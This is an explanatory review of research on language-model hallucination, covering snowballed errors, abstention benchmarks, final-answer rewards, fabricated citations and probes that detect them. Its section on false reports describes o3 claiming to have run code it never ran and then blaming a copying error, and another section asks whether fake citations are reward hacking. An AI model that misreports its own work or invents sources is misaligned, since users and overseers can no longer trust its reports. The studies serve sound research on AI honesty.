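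In real chains, errors probably cluster in a few hard steps, where the model may well show some doubt, and reasoning models sometimes go back and correct a mistake. One mistake can also make the next more likely, so a failed chain may contain many false statements. This doesn't lower the chance of a flawless chain, which depends only on how often a step goes wrong when all the earlier steps are right.

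Kalai and colleagues themselves give a good example of a slip. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did no better, with answers as high as 7. These models receive a word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, spelled the word out in its chain, checked each letter, and counted correctly.

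More computation removed this error, whereas an error penalty could at best have taught DeepSeek-V3 to decline an easy question. The comparison with R1 isn't perfectly clean, because R1 had extra training and the prompt asked for a number "with no commentary", which left V3 no room to spell anything out. But the prompt also asked for the number only "if you know", so V3 could have declined. The guessing explanation could cover why V3 gave a number at all, but the miscount itself is a matter of computation.

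### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered a yes-or-no question in their first word and explained the answer afterwards. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, chose questions that models were likely to get wrong by answering first. A transformer does only a limited amount of computation before each token, and these questions require more sequential steps than that allows. The first word is therefore often wrong, and the model has to continue from it.

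The researchers wrote 500 questions on whether a number is prime, 500 on whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and 500 on whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 answered yes or no in its first word about 96% of the time, and ChatGPT about 98%. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. When the models were wrong, they supported the answer with false details. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3577, but that product is 10731.

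Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its false details in a new conversation. GPT-4 correctly answered that 10733 is not divisible by 3. It rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucination" for a false claim that a model produces because it fits an earlier mistake, but would reject if asked about it separately.

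The design exaggerates the effect somewhat. Every number in the first set was prime, so a model with a habit of answering "no" would get them all wrong, and the same habit would then help it reject the false factors. But that habit can't explain the errors on the senator and flight questions, where the models wrongly answered "yes".

Snowballing is hard to explain as bluffing. When a model wrongly answers "no" to whether a number is prime, it may then give a false factor to support that answer. A grader who checks only whether the number is prime gives no credit for the factor, and the model could have recognised it as false. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make these claims because training teaches them to continue a text consistently with what it already contains. The opening "no" is closer to a guess, since the model gave it before doing the work the question required.

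When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, errors disappeared on questions about senators and fell to at most 10% on those about primes and 30% on those about flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a snowballed claim, which built on an earlier error in the chain of reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had two, and the next step used the flight that did not exist.

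Zhang and colleagues proposed training models to reason first and to take back their mistakes. Developers of reasoning models have since done much of this, but the models can still get stuck. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, describe chains that rephrase the same flawed thought again and again. Asked for a line from a television series, one model repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of room. Depending on the model, another model acting as judge found such repetition in about 6% to 18% of wrong answers. It is therefore a real cause of error, but not the usual one. (In long prose, too, one unsupported claim makes another more likely, according to *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026).)

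### Whether reasoning training adds falsehoods

The worry that reasoning makes models less truthful dates mainly from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reported that on a test with questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, which would fit the guessing explanation quite well.

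OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini because it declined to answer much more often. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning does not in itself prevent a model from abstaining. Even so, GPT-5 correctly answered less than two thirds of the FACTS questions it attempted.

Yao and colleagues compared open reasoning models with versions that do not write chains, and sorted them by how their developers had trained them. Some had learned first by imitating worked chains and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Others had gone through only one of these stages. The table gives a selection of their results, as the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly:

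| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, without and with reasoning | TriviaQA, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
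| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

Models trained by imitation alone also lost accuracy, and models trained in both stages gained it. Neither result would be expected if rewards for correct final answers were the whole problem. However, the table shows accuracy, not how often the models stated falsehoods, and a model can lose accuracy by declining to answer or never reaching an answer. Yao and colleagues also compared finished models whose training differed in other ways.

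Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report less favourable results for DeepSeek-R1, which hallucinated more on three other tests than DeepSeek-V3, a model that does not reason at length. In one of these tests, HaluEval, the model must choose the correct answer to a question from two options. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect steps in its chain of reasoning. Because this sample excludes questions that V3 got wrong, it can't show how many of V3's errors R1 avoided.

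The guessing explanation still does not easily explain the HaluEval errors. The test required R1 to choose between two answers, so its errors did not come from answering when it could have abstained. The test favored correct answers, but R1's own reasoning led it to wrong ones.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2026, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a continuing debate about models that went through both stages of training. The conflicting results probably come partly from differences between the tests. A chain of reasoning may help a model recall a fact, as SimpleQA requires, but mislead it when it has to judge between two plausible statements.

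### Answers that the chain does not support

Questions with no good answer are a better test of the guessing explanation, because any definite answer is unwarranted. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others omit essential information, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A model passes if it declines, asks for more information or expresses uncertainty.

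The researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects their training was meant to help with. But both models were trained to imitate worked chains of reasoning, so no reward for lucky answers acted on them directly. They may have learned to abstain less because nearly all the chains they imitated ended in an answer.

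Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse during reinforcement learning, when the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify. This is much better evidence for the training claim, because it compares the same model before and after a reward for correctness. A small language model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so modest differences call for some caution.

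The chains often contained doubt that the final answers did not. When the judge read the chain as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but it also found them where the question had a perfectly good answer. An example from Yao and colleagues shows how doubt can drop out along the way. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group, a model decided in its chain on Freddie Keppard, adding that it was "not entirely confident". It then named Fred Hager, with no hedge at all. (The answer key has Keppard, but the group was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

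Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs of doubt inside reasoning models. They gave five open models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. In the main comparison, the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise they invented the missing information or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

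The researchers interrupted the failed chains at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that had gone round in circles, the model could correctly say that it didn't know. It could also usually explain what was wrong with the problem, but the researchers had already told it that the problem was unanswerable when they asked for the explanation. Better evidence comes from probes that separated solvable from unsolvable problems. Their accuracy rose as the chain went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models.

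Liu and colleagues also showed that a system could use this information by monitoring the network's activity during reasoning and encouraging abstention when the signal was strong. Without retraining the models, this raised abstention on unsolvable problems to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable ones fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. In these models, information that should have led to abstention was therefore present during the chain of reasoning but had too little effect on the answer.

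This is close to what the decision claim requires, closer than a slip or a snowballed claim could be. The cautions about Nguyen and colleagues' results apply here too, because the signal concerns faulty questions and the rewards did not vary. Yona and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for persistence, so they complete a line of reasoning when they should abandon it. That is plausible, but supporting the argument requires an experiment that changes only the rewards.

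### False reports about the model's own work

A model can also be wrong about what it has just done. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, reports that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, it blamed a copying error.

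Transluce's researchers searched for conversations of this kind, partly with automated agents, and tested a version that OpenAI had not yet released. Their examples therefore provide little evidence of how often ordinary users met the problem, but the explanations they considered are relevant to the guessing explanation.

One possible explanation is that the model could no longer see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's system removed the chain from the conversation once the model had replied. If the user then asked how it had found the number, the model had no record to consult and could only produce a plausible account. As with the question about a stranger's birthday, the information is missing, and an honest reply would say so. But a missing chain can't explain a false claim in the model's first reply, made before anyone has asked about its methods.

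Transluce also suggested that rewards for correct final answers might encourage blind guessing, and that pretending to use a code tool might help a model on some training problems. A model that works through a program line by line, as if running it, may well reach the right number more often. A grader who checks only the number then also rewards the false claim that the code was run. Imitation probably plays a part too, since programmers who post results online have usually run their code. The model doesn't have to be unsure of anything in either case, so "guessing" describes these false reports badly even if the rewards encouraged them.

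### Rewards for lucky chains

Much of this evidence looks like a case against the guessing explanation, but its defenders have a good reply. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer also pays for chains that reach it by luck. A common method, which Li and Ng describe, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives every attempt a reward of 1 or 0. It then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

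Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. One reaches the right number through a faulty step, six reach wrong numbers, and one ends in "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. Training therefore reinforces the faulty step, and discourages the abstention as much as each wrong answer.

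If all eight attempts fail, they all receive the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. Li and Ng prove a stricter version of this: a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it receives no signal to change. Final-answer rewards can therefore leave a confident error in place even when the model isn't guessing. The proof requires complete certainty, because a model that gave the right answer even occasionally would receive some signal. As a remedy, Li and Ng add a reward for each sentence of the chain that agrees with supplied evidence and a penalty for each that contradicts it, and they report fewer hallucinations as a result.

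Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) test the reply most directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every problem came with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only correct answers earned a point. After training, all four models declined unanswerable questions much less often. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, its refusal rate on one set of word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

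They then repeated the training with one change. They replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table gives percentages after ordinary training and after training with the unsolvable problems:

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable competition problems declined | MATH-500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 70 → 70 |
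| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 72 → 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 70 → 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 43 → 40 |

In three of the four models, abstention recovered to far above the level seen after ordinary training, with little loss in performance on MATH-500. The smallest model hardly changed until at least 30% of its problems were unsolvable. These results strongly support the training claim as it applies to unsupported final answers.

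It is less clear what the models learned. In ordinary training every problem had an answer, so a model could have stopped declining because it learned that mathematics problems are solvable, without learning to bluff. The new training also favors abstaining on some sound problems that a model is unlikely to solve. If a problem has a 10% chance of being unsolvable, "I don't know" earns 0.1 points on average. If the model has a 5% chance of solving it when it is solvable, answering earns only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 points on average, so the model should decline. This might explain part of the drop in accuracy of 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of harder competition problems.

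The models may also have learned to decline too often. After the new training, which covered only mathematics, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they did not test it on factual questions that have answers, and a model that declined every factual question would have scored at least as high. Training that penalises wrong answers to solvable questions is a better test of whether a model can learn when to doubt its answers.

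An experiment in *AbstentionBench* complements Shi and colleagues' experiment by changing the amount of computation instead of the training. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped one reasoning model's chains at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With longer chains, it solved more problems, but it abstained on unanswerable ones about as often in one set of mathematics problems and less often in another. Extra computation thus removed errors like miscounting letters without making the model more willing to decline. Shi and colleagues' new rewards had nearly the opposite effect. Most of the models declined far more often, but they were no better at solving problems. If the guessing explanation covered slips as well as unsupported answers, a reward for declining should have fixed both, but a model that declines a problem because it might slip still can't solve it.

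## Fabricated citations

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek's model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and one of Meta's Llama models gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. None of them gave the right title or year. Kalai and colleagues treat these answers as a more elaborate version of a wrong birthday, but a guessed birthday is right once in 365 times, while an invented title almost never matches a real work.

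Early chatbots invented references very often. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. In a later test described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for 166 machine-learning papers, and only 64% to 68% of the suggestions existed. All these models are old by the standards of 2026, but fake references still get into print. An audit of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences found them in 0.28% of papers from 2024 and 2.59% of those from 2025. (That figure depends on how carefully authors check their references as well as on how often models invent them.)

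### What a guess at a reference earns

Under binary grading, abstaining is never the better choice, since even an invented title has a tiny chance of being real, but that chance is too small to have much effect on training. Suppose a model attempts each question eight times during reinforcement learning and earns a point for each right answer. If it guesses birthdays at random, about 2% of these groups will contain a correct guess for training to reinforce, compared with practically none if it invents titles. A grader who looks up the reference gives an invented one the same zero as "I don't know", so training favors neither. Binary grading can explain why training fails to remove invented references, but not why models produce them in the first place.

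Some doubtful references are much more likely to be real, because the model has partly memorized a real work. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had several models list titles on computer science topics, and 53% of GPT-4's titles were real. A model that offers a title with an even chance of being real is guessing in the ordinary sense. If someone asks for five references and counts the real ones, filling the list can also only raise the count, because fakes aren't penalized. The guessing explanation therefore covers partly memorized references reasonably well but has trouble with pure inventions.

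A grader who doesn't look references up creates a different incentive. The following table compares average scores, assuming that this grader gives a point to any reply that looks properly sourced:

| Reply | Grader checks, no penalty | Grader checks, target 0.75 | Grader does not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference the model is sure of | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A half-remembered reference, 50% likely to be real | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
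| An invented reference | about 0 | about −3 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody checks whether a cited work exists, the chance that it is real doesn't affect the score. A model would gain by inventing a reference even if it assigned zero probability to the work existing. This is more like padding a bibliography that nobody will read than guessing on an exam. The claim that training rewards answering over declining still holds, but the reason is no longer that a guess might be right.

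Kalai and colleagues touch on this problem in a note to their survey of ten benchmarks. Four of the ten are graded by a language model, which they warn may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. Preference training is probably more vulnerable to it, because raters compare whole answers and looking up every reference takes time. The proposed penalty for errors has no effect when the grader accepts a fake reference as real, so developers would have to pay to have references checked before a confidence target could help.

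### References that a model should have learned

The statistical argument about pretraining doesn't explain invented references well either, as Kalai and Vempala themselves pointed out in 2023. Their theorem applies only to facts that are missing from the training text, and few publications should be missing. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, because authors want people to find their work. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", except perhaps for very recent publications.

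The theorem only sets a lower limit on errors, so it does not imply that models will get references right. As restated in *Innovation* (2026), it makes hallucination unavoidable for a calibrated model only if the probability of facts missing from the training text exceeds a small error term. Where few facts are missing, the theorem does not imply any errors, and any that occur must have another cause.

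Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one such cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to store everything else it has learned. Limited capacity would explain why looking up references in a database helps even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text. It is also consistent with the revised article in *Nature*, which lists fabricated references among the errors of poor models.

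Some evidence suggests that models recall well-known works better than obscure ones. In the test of 166 papers, the real references that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the papers' authors had used. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also describes an economics study in which GPT-3.5's references became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised. Limited capacity and failed recall would both produce this pattern, but neither explains why a model that can't recall a reference makes one up instead of saying so.

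### What changes when a user asks for sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether training rewards fake references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal would be a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before he queried any model, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

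He wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, academic literature and medicine, divided equally among three kinds:

- Well known. The question calls for a work that exists and that many others cite.
- Obscure but real. The work exists, but only 2 to 49 others cite it, so a model has probably not memorised it.
- Unanswerable. No such work exists. Naboulsi searched several databases and rejected any question that came close to a real title.

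A model that fabricates only because it lacks the right reference should fabricate about as often on obscure questions as on unanswerable ones, since it can't supply a real reference for either. Naboulsi instead predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where he thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest.

The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from three series of open models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference training, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

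- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation;
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, and no mention of sources.

Naboulsi's study produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in several databases, and a language model with web search checked the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, and as clean if it had no citations. Naboulsi left out answers if all their citations were unverifiable.

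Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in the post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the base models it lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they almost stopped citing. The model weights were the same under every prompt, so the request itself caused these changes. Longer answers have more room for citations, but length explains only part of the rise. When Naboulsi asked the post-trained models for long answers without mentioning sources, they fabricated citations in about 45% of them, 28 percentage points less than when he asked for citations.

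These figures include a correction. Naboulsi had planned to accept every citation that the database program identified as real, but when he checked 20 of them by hand, 8 were fake, so he had the language model re-examine 6,852 such citations. Without this correction, the request for citations raises fabrication from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the gap between that request and the request for length is 12.6 points. The direction of the results is secure, but their size depends heavily on how one checks the citations.

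Post-training also increased fabrication. On obscure questions, Naboulsi estimates that it rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the last stage. But the rise was not clearly steeper than on well-known questions, where the odds of fabrication grew by a factor of about 2.4 per stage. The factor for obscure questions was 1.09 times as large, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21.

The 12 checkpoints gave the experiment only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered, so he added three more: another post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B. This raised the chance to 83%, but the predicted concentration still did not appear. If anything, fabrication now rose slightly less steeply on obscure questions. The effect of asking for citations hardly changed in the post-trained models, where it raised fabrication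 from 35.2% to 74.9%. However, the Qwen base model behaved like a post-trained one, with a rise from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

### Reward, compliance or imitation

Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". His results are consistent with models having been rewarded for appearing to cite sources, but they also fit two simpler explanations. Post-trained models may be following instructions, so they give two citations when asked for two, even if they don't know any. Or they may have learned what a good answer looks like from examples with references, and imitate the format without citing real sources.

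The stage at which fabrication rises helps to separate these readings. The table shows the share of answers that contained any citation and the share that contained a fake one, across all questions and prompts. The last column divides the second by the first, after leaving out the few answers whose citations Naboulsi could not verify:

| Model | Stage | Answers with citations | Answers with a fake citation | Fake among answers with citations |
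|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5% | 3% | 64% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 55% | 34% | 62% |
| | Preference training | 76% | 49% | 65% |
| | Final release | 76% | 49% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 21% | 9% | 44% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 36% | 58% |
| | Preference training | 80% | 51% | 64% |
| | Final release | 80% | 53% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Base | 19% | 9% | 49% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 67% | 29% | 43% |
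| | Preference training | 84% | 41% | 48% |
| | Final release | 84% | 41% | 48% |

Between 60% and 68% of the total rise came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no grader scores its own. Developers may have picked the examples partly because they looked well sourced, which would indirectly reward that appearance without anyone checking the references, but the model itself is only imitating. Preference training then added 12 to 16 points. A reward for looking sourced could well explain this part, because at this stage a person or an automated grader compares answers and may not check their references.

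The last stage of training added almost nothing. For the Tülu models, this stage was reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, the kind of training most like an exam with binary grading, and it made them abstain less in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. Fabricated references therefore seem to have a different cause from the unsupported answers in those tests. One would expect this if rewarding right answers encourages guesses that sometimes succeed but does little to encourage inventions that almost never do.

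The last column of the table shows that in OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu model, an answer with citations was about as likely to include a fake before post-training as after it. Post-training mostly changed how often these models cited. Only the smaller Tülu model became clearly less reliable when it did cite, partly because its answers with citations came to contain more of them, about 1.8 on average instead of 1.2. The comparison is rough, because the OLMo base model gave only about 190 answers with citations and base models may cite on different questions. But it suggests that base models fabricate less because they rarely cite, not because they are more careful.

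The number of citations also accounts for part of the effect of asking for them. Across all models, answers contained an average of 1.48 citations when the prompt requested them and 0.87 when it was only the question. If each citation independently had a 45% chance of being fake, an answer with two citations would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one fake. In the analysis of 15 checkpoints, the effect of the request on the odds differed between post-trained and base models by a factor of 6.75, which fell to 2.28 when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations. He cautions that the adjustment doesn't isolate a separate tendency to fabricate, because the request changes the number of citations.

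The rates for each kind of question, pooled over the original 12 checkpoints, give some support to the view that models are following instructions:

| Questions | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty preferred | Longer answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure but real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

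The request for citations had its largest effect on well-known questions, where the model is most likely to know a real reference. Longer answers had no such effect on these questions. Since the prompt asked for at least two citations, a model that knew only one suitable work may have invented a second. Agrawal and colleagues put similar pressure on a model by asking for five existing references and telling it to output only the titles.

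Instruction-following can't fully explain the fabrication, because post-trained models also fabricated far more than base models when the prompt contained only the question. The structure of the fake references suggests imitation too. Agrawal and colleagues found that many invented titles combined parts of real ones. For example, a model could have made "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" from a real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud. Walters and Wilder found real journal names and often real authors attached to titles that did not exist. Hyperlinks appeared in 18% of the fabricated references and 5% of the real ones. The strict form of a reference is easy to learn but its contents are hard to memorise, so a model trained on many examples will learn the form first.

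To test whether a careless grader would reward this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a simple judge on four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors' names and the journals looked. The training data were Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models. In 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, the judge preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time. It was rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing detail, since its preference fell to 51.6% when both answers had the same number, and nearly all of those 904 pairs were ties.

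This shows that a grader who counts citations would favour the models that fabricate more. It doesn't show that any developer's reward model works this way. It does weaken the main evidence against reward hacking, cited by Naboulsi, that fabrication did not rise most steeply on obscure questions. A grader who only counts citations rewards a fake one equally on any subject, so this crude reward would produce a broad rise.

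Imitation probably accounts for most of the rise during training, and instruction-following for much of the effect of the request. A reward for looking sourced may have added to both. Testing this would require training copies of one model under rewards that differ only in whether the grader checks the references. Naboulsi studied checkpoints whose developers had already chosen the rewards, so the study can't separate the effect of a reward from the effects of everything else that changed between stages.

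The study has other limits. Naboulsi, its only author, works at a company called Sparq and paid for the research himself. He alone labelled the citations used to validate the checking procedure. In a sample of 150, 78% of the citations that the procedure called fabricated were fake by his labels, and it caught 78% of the fakes. Partway through, the language model that did the checking became more likely to call citations fabricated, although he found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

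The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters and no search tools, and none was a leading commercial model. Search may reduce the problem without removing it. Naboulsi cites research in which commercial legal tools that consult a database still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Whether a model can tell that a reference is fake

The decision claim requires a model to have some doubt about a reference it invents. Agrawal, Adam Kalai and colleagues looked for this doubt by questioning models about their own references. They had six models each produce 1,000 titles, five for each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as real if a web search found it. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand and agreed with the search at least 99% of the time. The share of invented titles ranged from 47% for GPT-4 to 77% for a version of Llama 2.

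They then tested each model in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work existed and recorded how often the model answered yes. In the indirect method, they asked in three separate conversations who had written it. If the work were real and the model had memorized it, the author lists should agree. When asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", for example, one model listed Mark Braverman and three others in one conversation, and Ran Gelles and two others in another, with no name in common.

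For GPT-4, the best direct question separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and the question about authors reached 0.878. Both exceed the range that Yona and colleagues consider typical of factual questions, and combining the methods did better. But the methods were not effective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models, so the ability to recognize invented titles may depend on how capable the model is.

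The indirect method fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three conversations, named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The error about Obama's birthplace also came from a strong association.

Agrawal and colleagues say that a model can "know" in this sense when it is hallucinating a reference, and they suggest that the fault may lie in how it generates text rather than in what it has learned. But the model's answers showed doubt only when someone asked about a finished title in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected the false factors it had given for prime numbers in much the same way. A model that writes a title one token at a time may not have information about whether the title is real when it starts, and the prompt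 for five titles did not include the option of giving fewer.

Naboulsi looked for a similar signal inside the smaller Tülu model. He first trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements about general subjects. It separated true from false in new statements of that kind with an AUROC of 0.947, but scored 0.434 on the model's citations. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so 0.434 is no better than chance. He then trained a second probe on citations, and it reached 0.886 on citations from different questions. These results agree with Orgad and colleagues' finding that truth probes work within a skill but rarely transfer to others.

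It is less clear what the successful probe detects. Naboulsi tested whether it was detecting the question's difficulty, and a probe trained to read difficulty scored only 0.522 at spotting fakes. But his measure of difficulty had only five levels and was based on how often the base model cited anything for that question. The probe might also be detecting whether a title is familiar, like the signals for known names that Ferrando and colleagues found. A familiarity signal would still help catch fakes, but it need not mean that the model represents the work as nonexistent. Naboulsi claims only that one can read the signal from the model's activations, not that the model knows a citation is fake.

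The probe reads the tokens of the citation itself, so, like Agrawal and colleagues' questions, it shows what we can learn once the model has begun to write the reference. The result also comes from a compressed copy of one small model, because Naboulsi's computer could not hold a larger one.

His prompts test more directly whether models can act on their uncertainty. When he told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with citations fell from 68% to 32%. Fabrication fell by 29% on well-known questions, 72% on obscure ones and 75% on unanswerable ones. If the models had cited half as often on every kind of question, it should have fallen by about half on each, so they apparently withheld citations more often where they had no real reference to give.

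This is modest evidence for part of the decision claim, since the models' behaviour seems to have depended on their knowledge and on the preference stated in the prompt. But these are raw rates pooled over base and post-trained models, and they don't show how many real citations the models also withheld. The permission also helped some models far more than others. Because the instruction came at the time of the reply, the result shows that some models can hold back a doubtful reference when told to, but not that rewards during training taught them to supply one.

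## False details in long answers

A biography can contain fifty true statements and two false ones, but Kalai and colleagues built the guessing explanation around questions with a single answer, such as a person's birthday. They extend it to longer texts in a few sentences. They count a biography with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they grant that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination, depending on the number of errors. In the *Nature* article, they treat errors as an abstract set, partly to avoid disputes about responses that contain several vague claims.

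The pretraining theorem still applies to long texts under this definition, because its proof only requires that every text be either valid or an error. But it then gives a lower bound on the share of texts that contain a falsehood, not on the number of falsehoods. A model that gets one date wrong in every biography has the same error rate as a model that invents half of each one.

### Judging whole texts or single claims

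Suppose that a biography makes 50 claims, each with a 98% chance of being true regardless of the others. The chance that the whole text is true is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

At a confidence target of 0.5 for the whole text, an error loses 1 point. The biography would earn about −0.27 points on average, so the model should withhold it. If the target is instead 0.9 for each claim, a false claim loses 9 points. Each claim then earns 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8 points on average, so the model should write all 50, even though this target sounds stricter.

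The model does have a third option, which is to write less. Kalai and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that gives the most useful response in which it has the required confidence, and a shorter biography may qualify where a longer one doesn't. The table shows the largest number of claims that a text can contain and still meet a target for the whole:

| Chance that each claim is true | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
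|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 98% | 34 | 14 | 5 |
| 99% | 68 | 28 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 287 | 105 |

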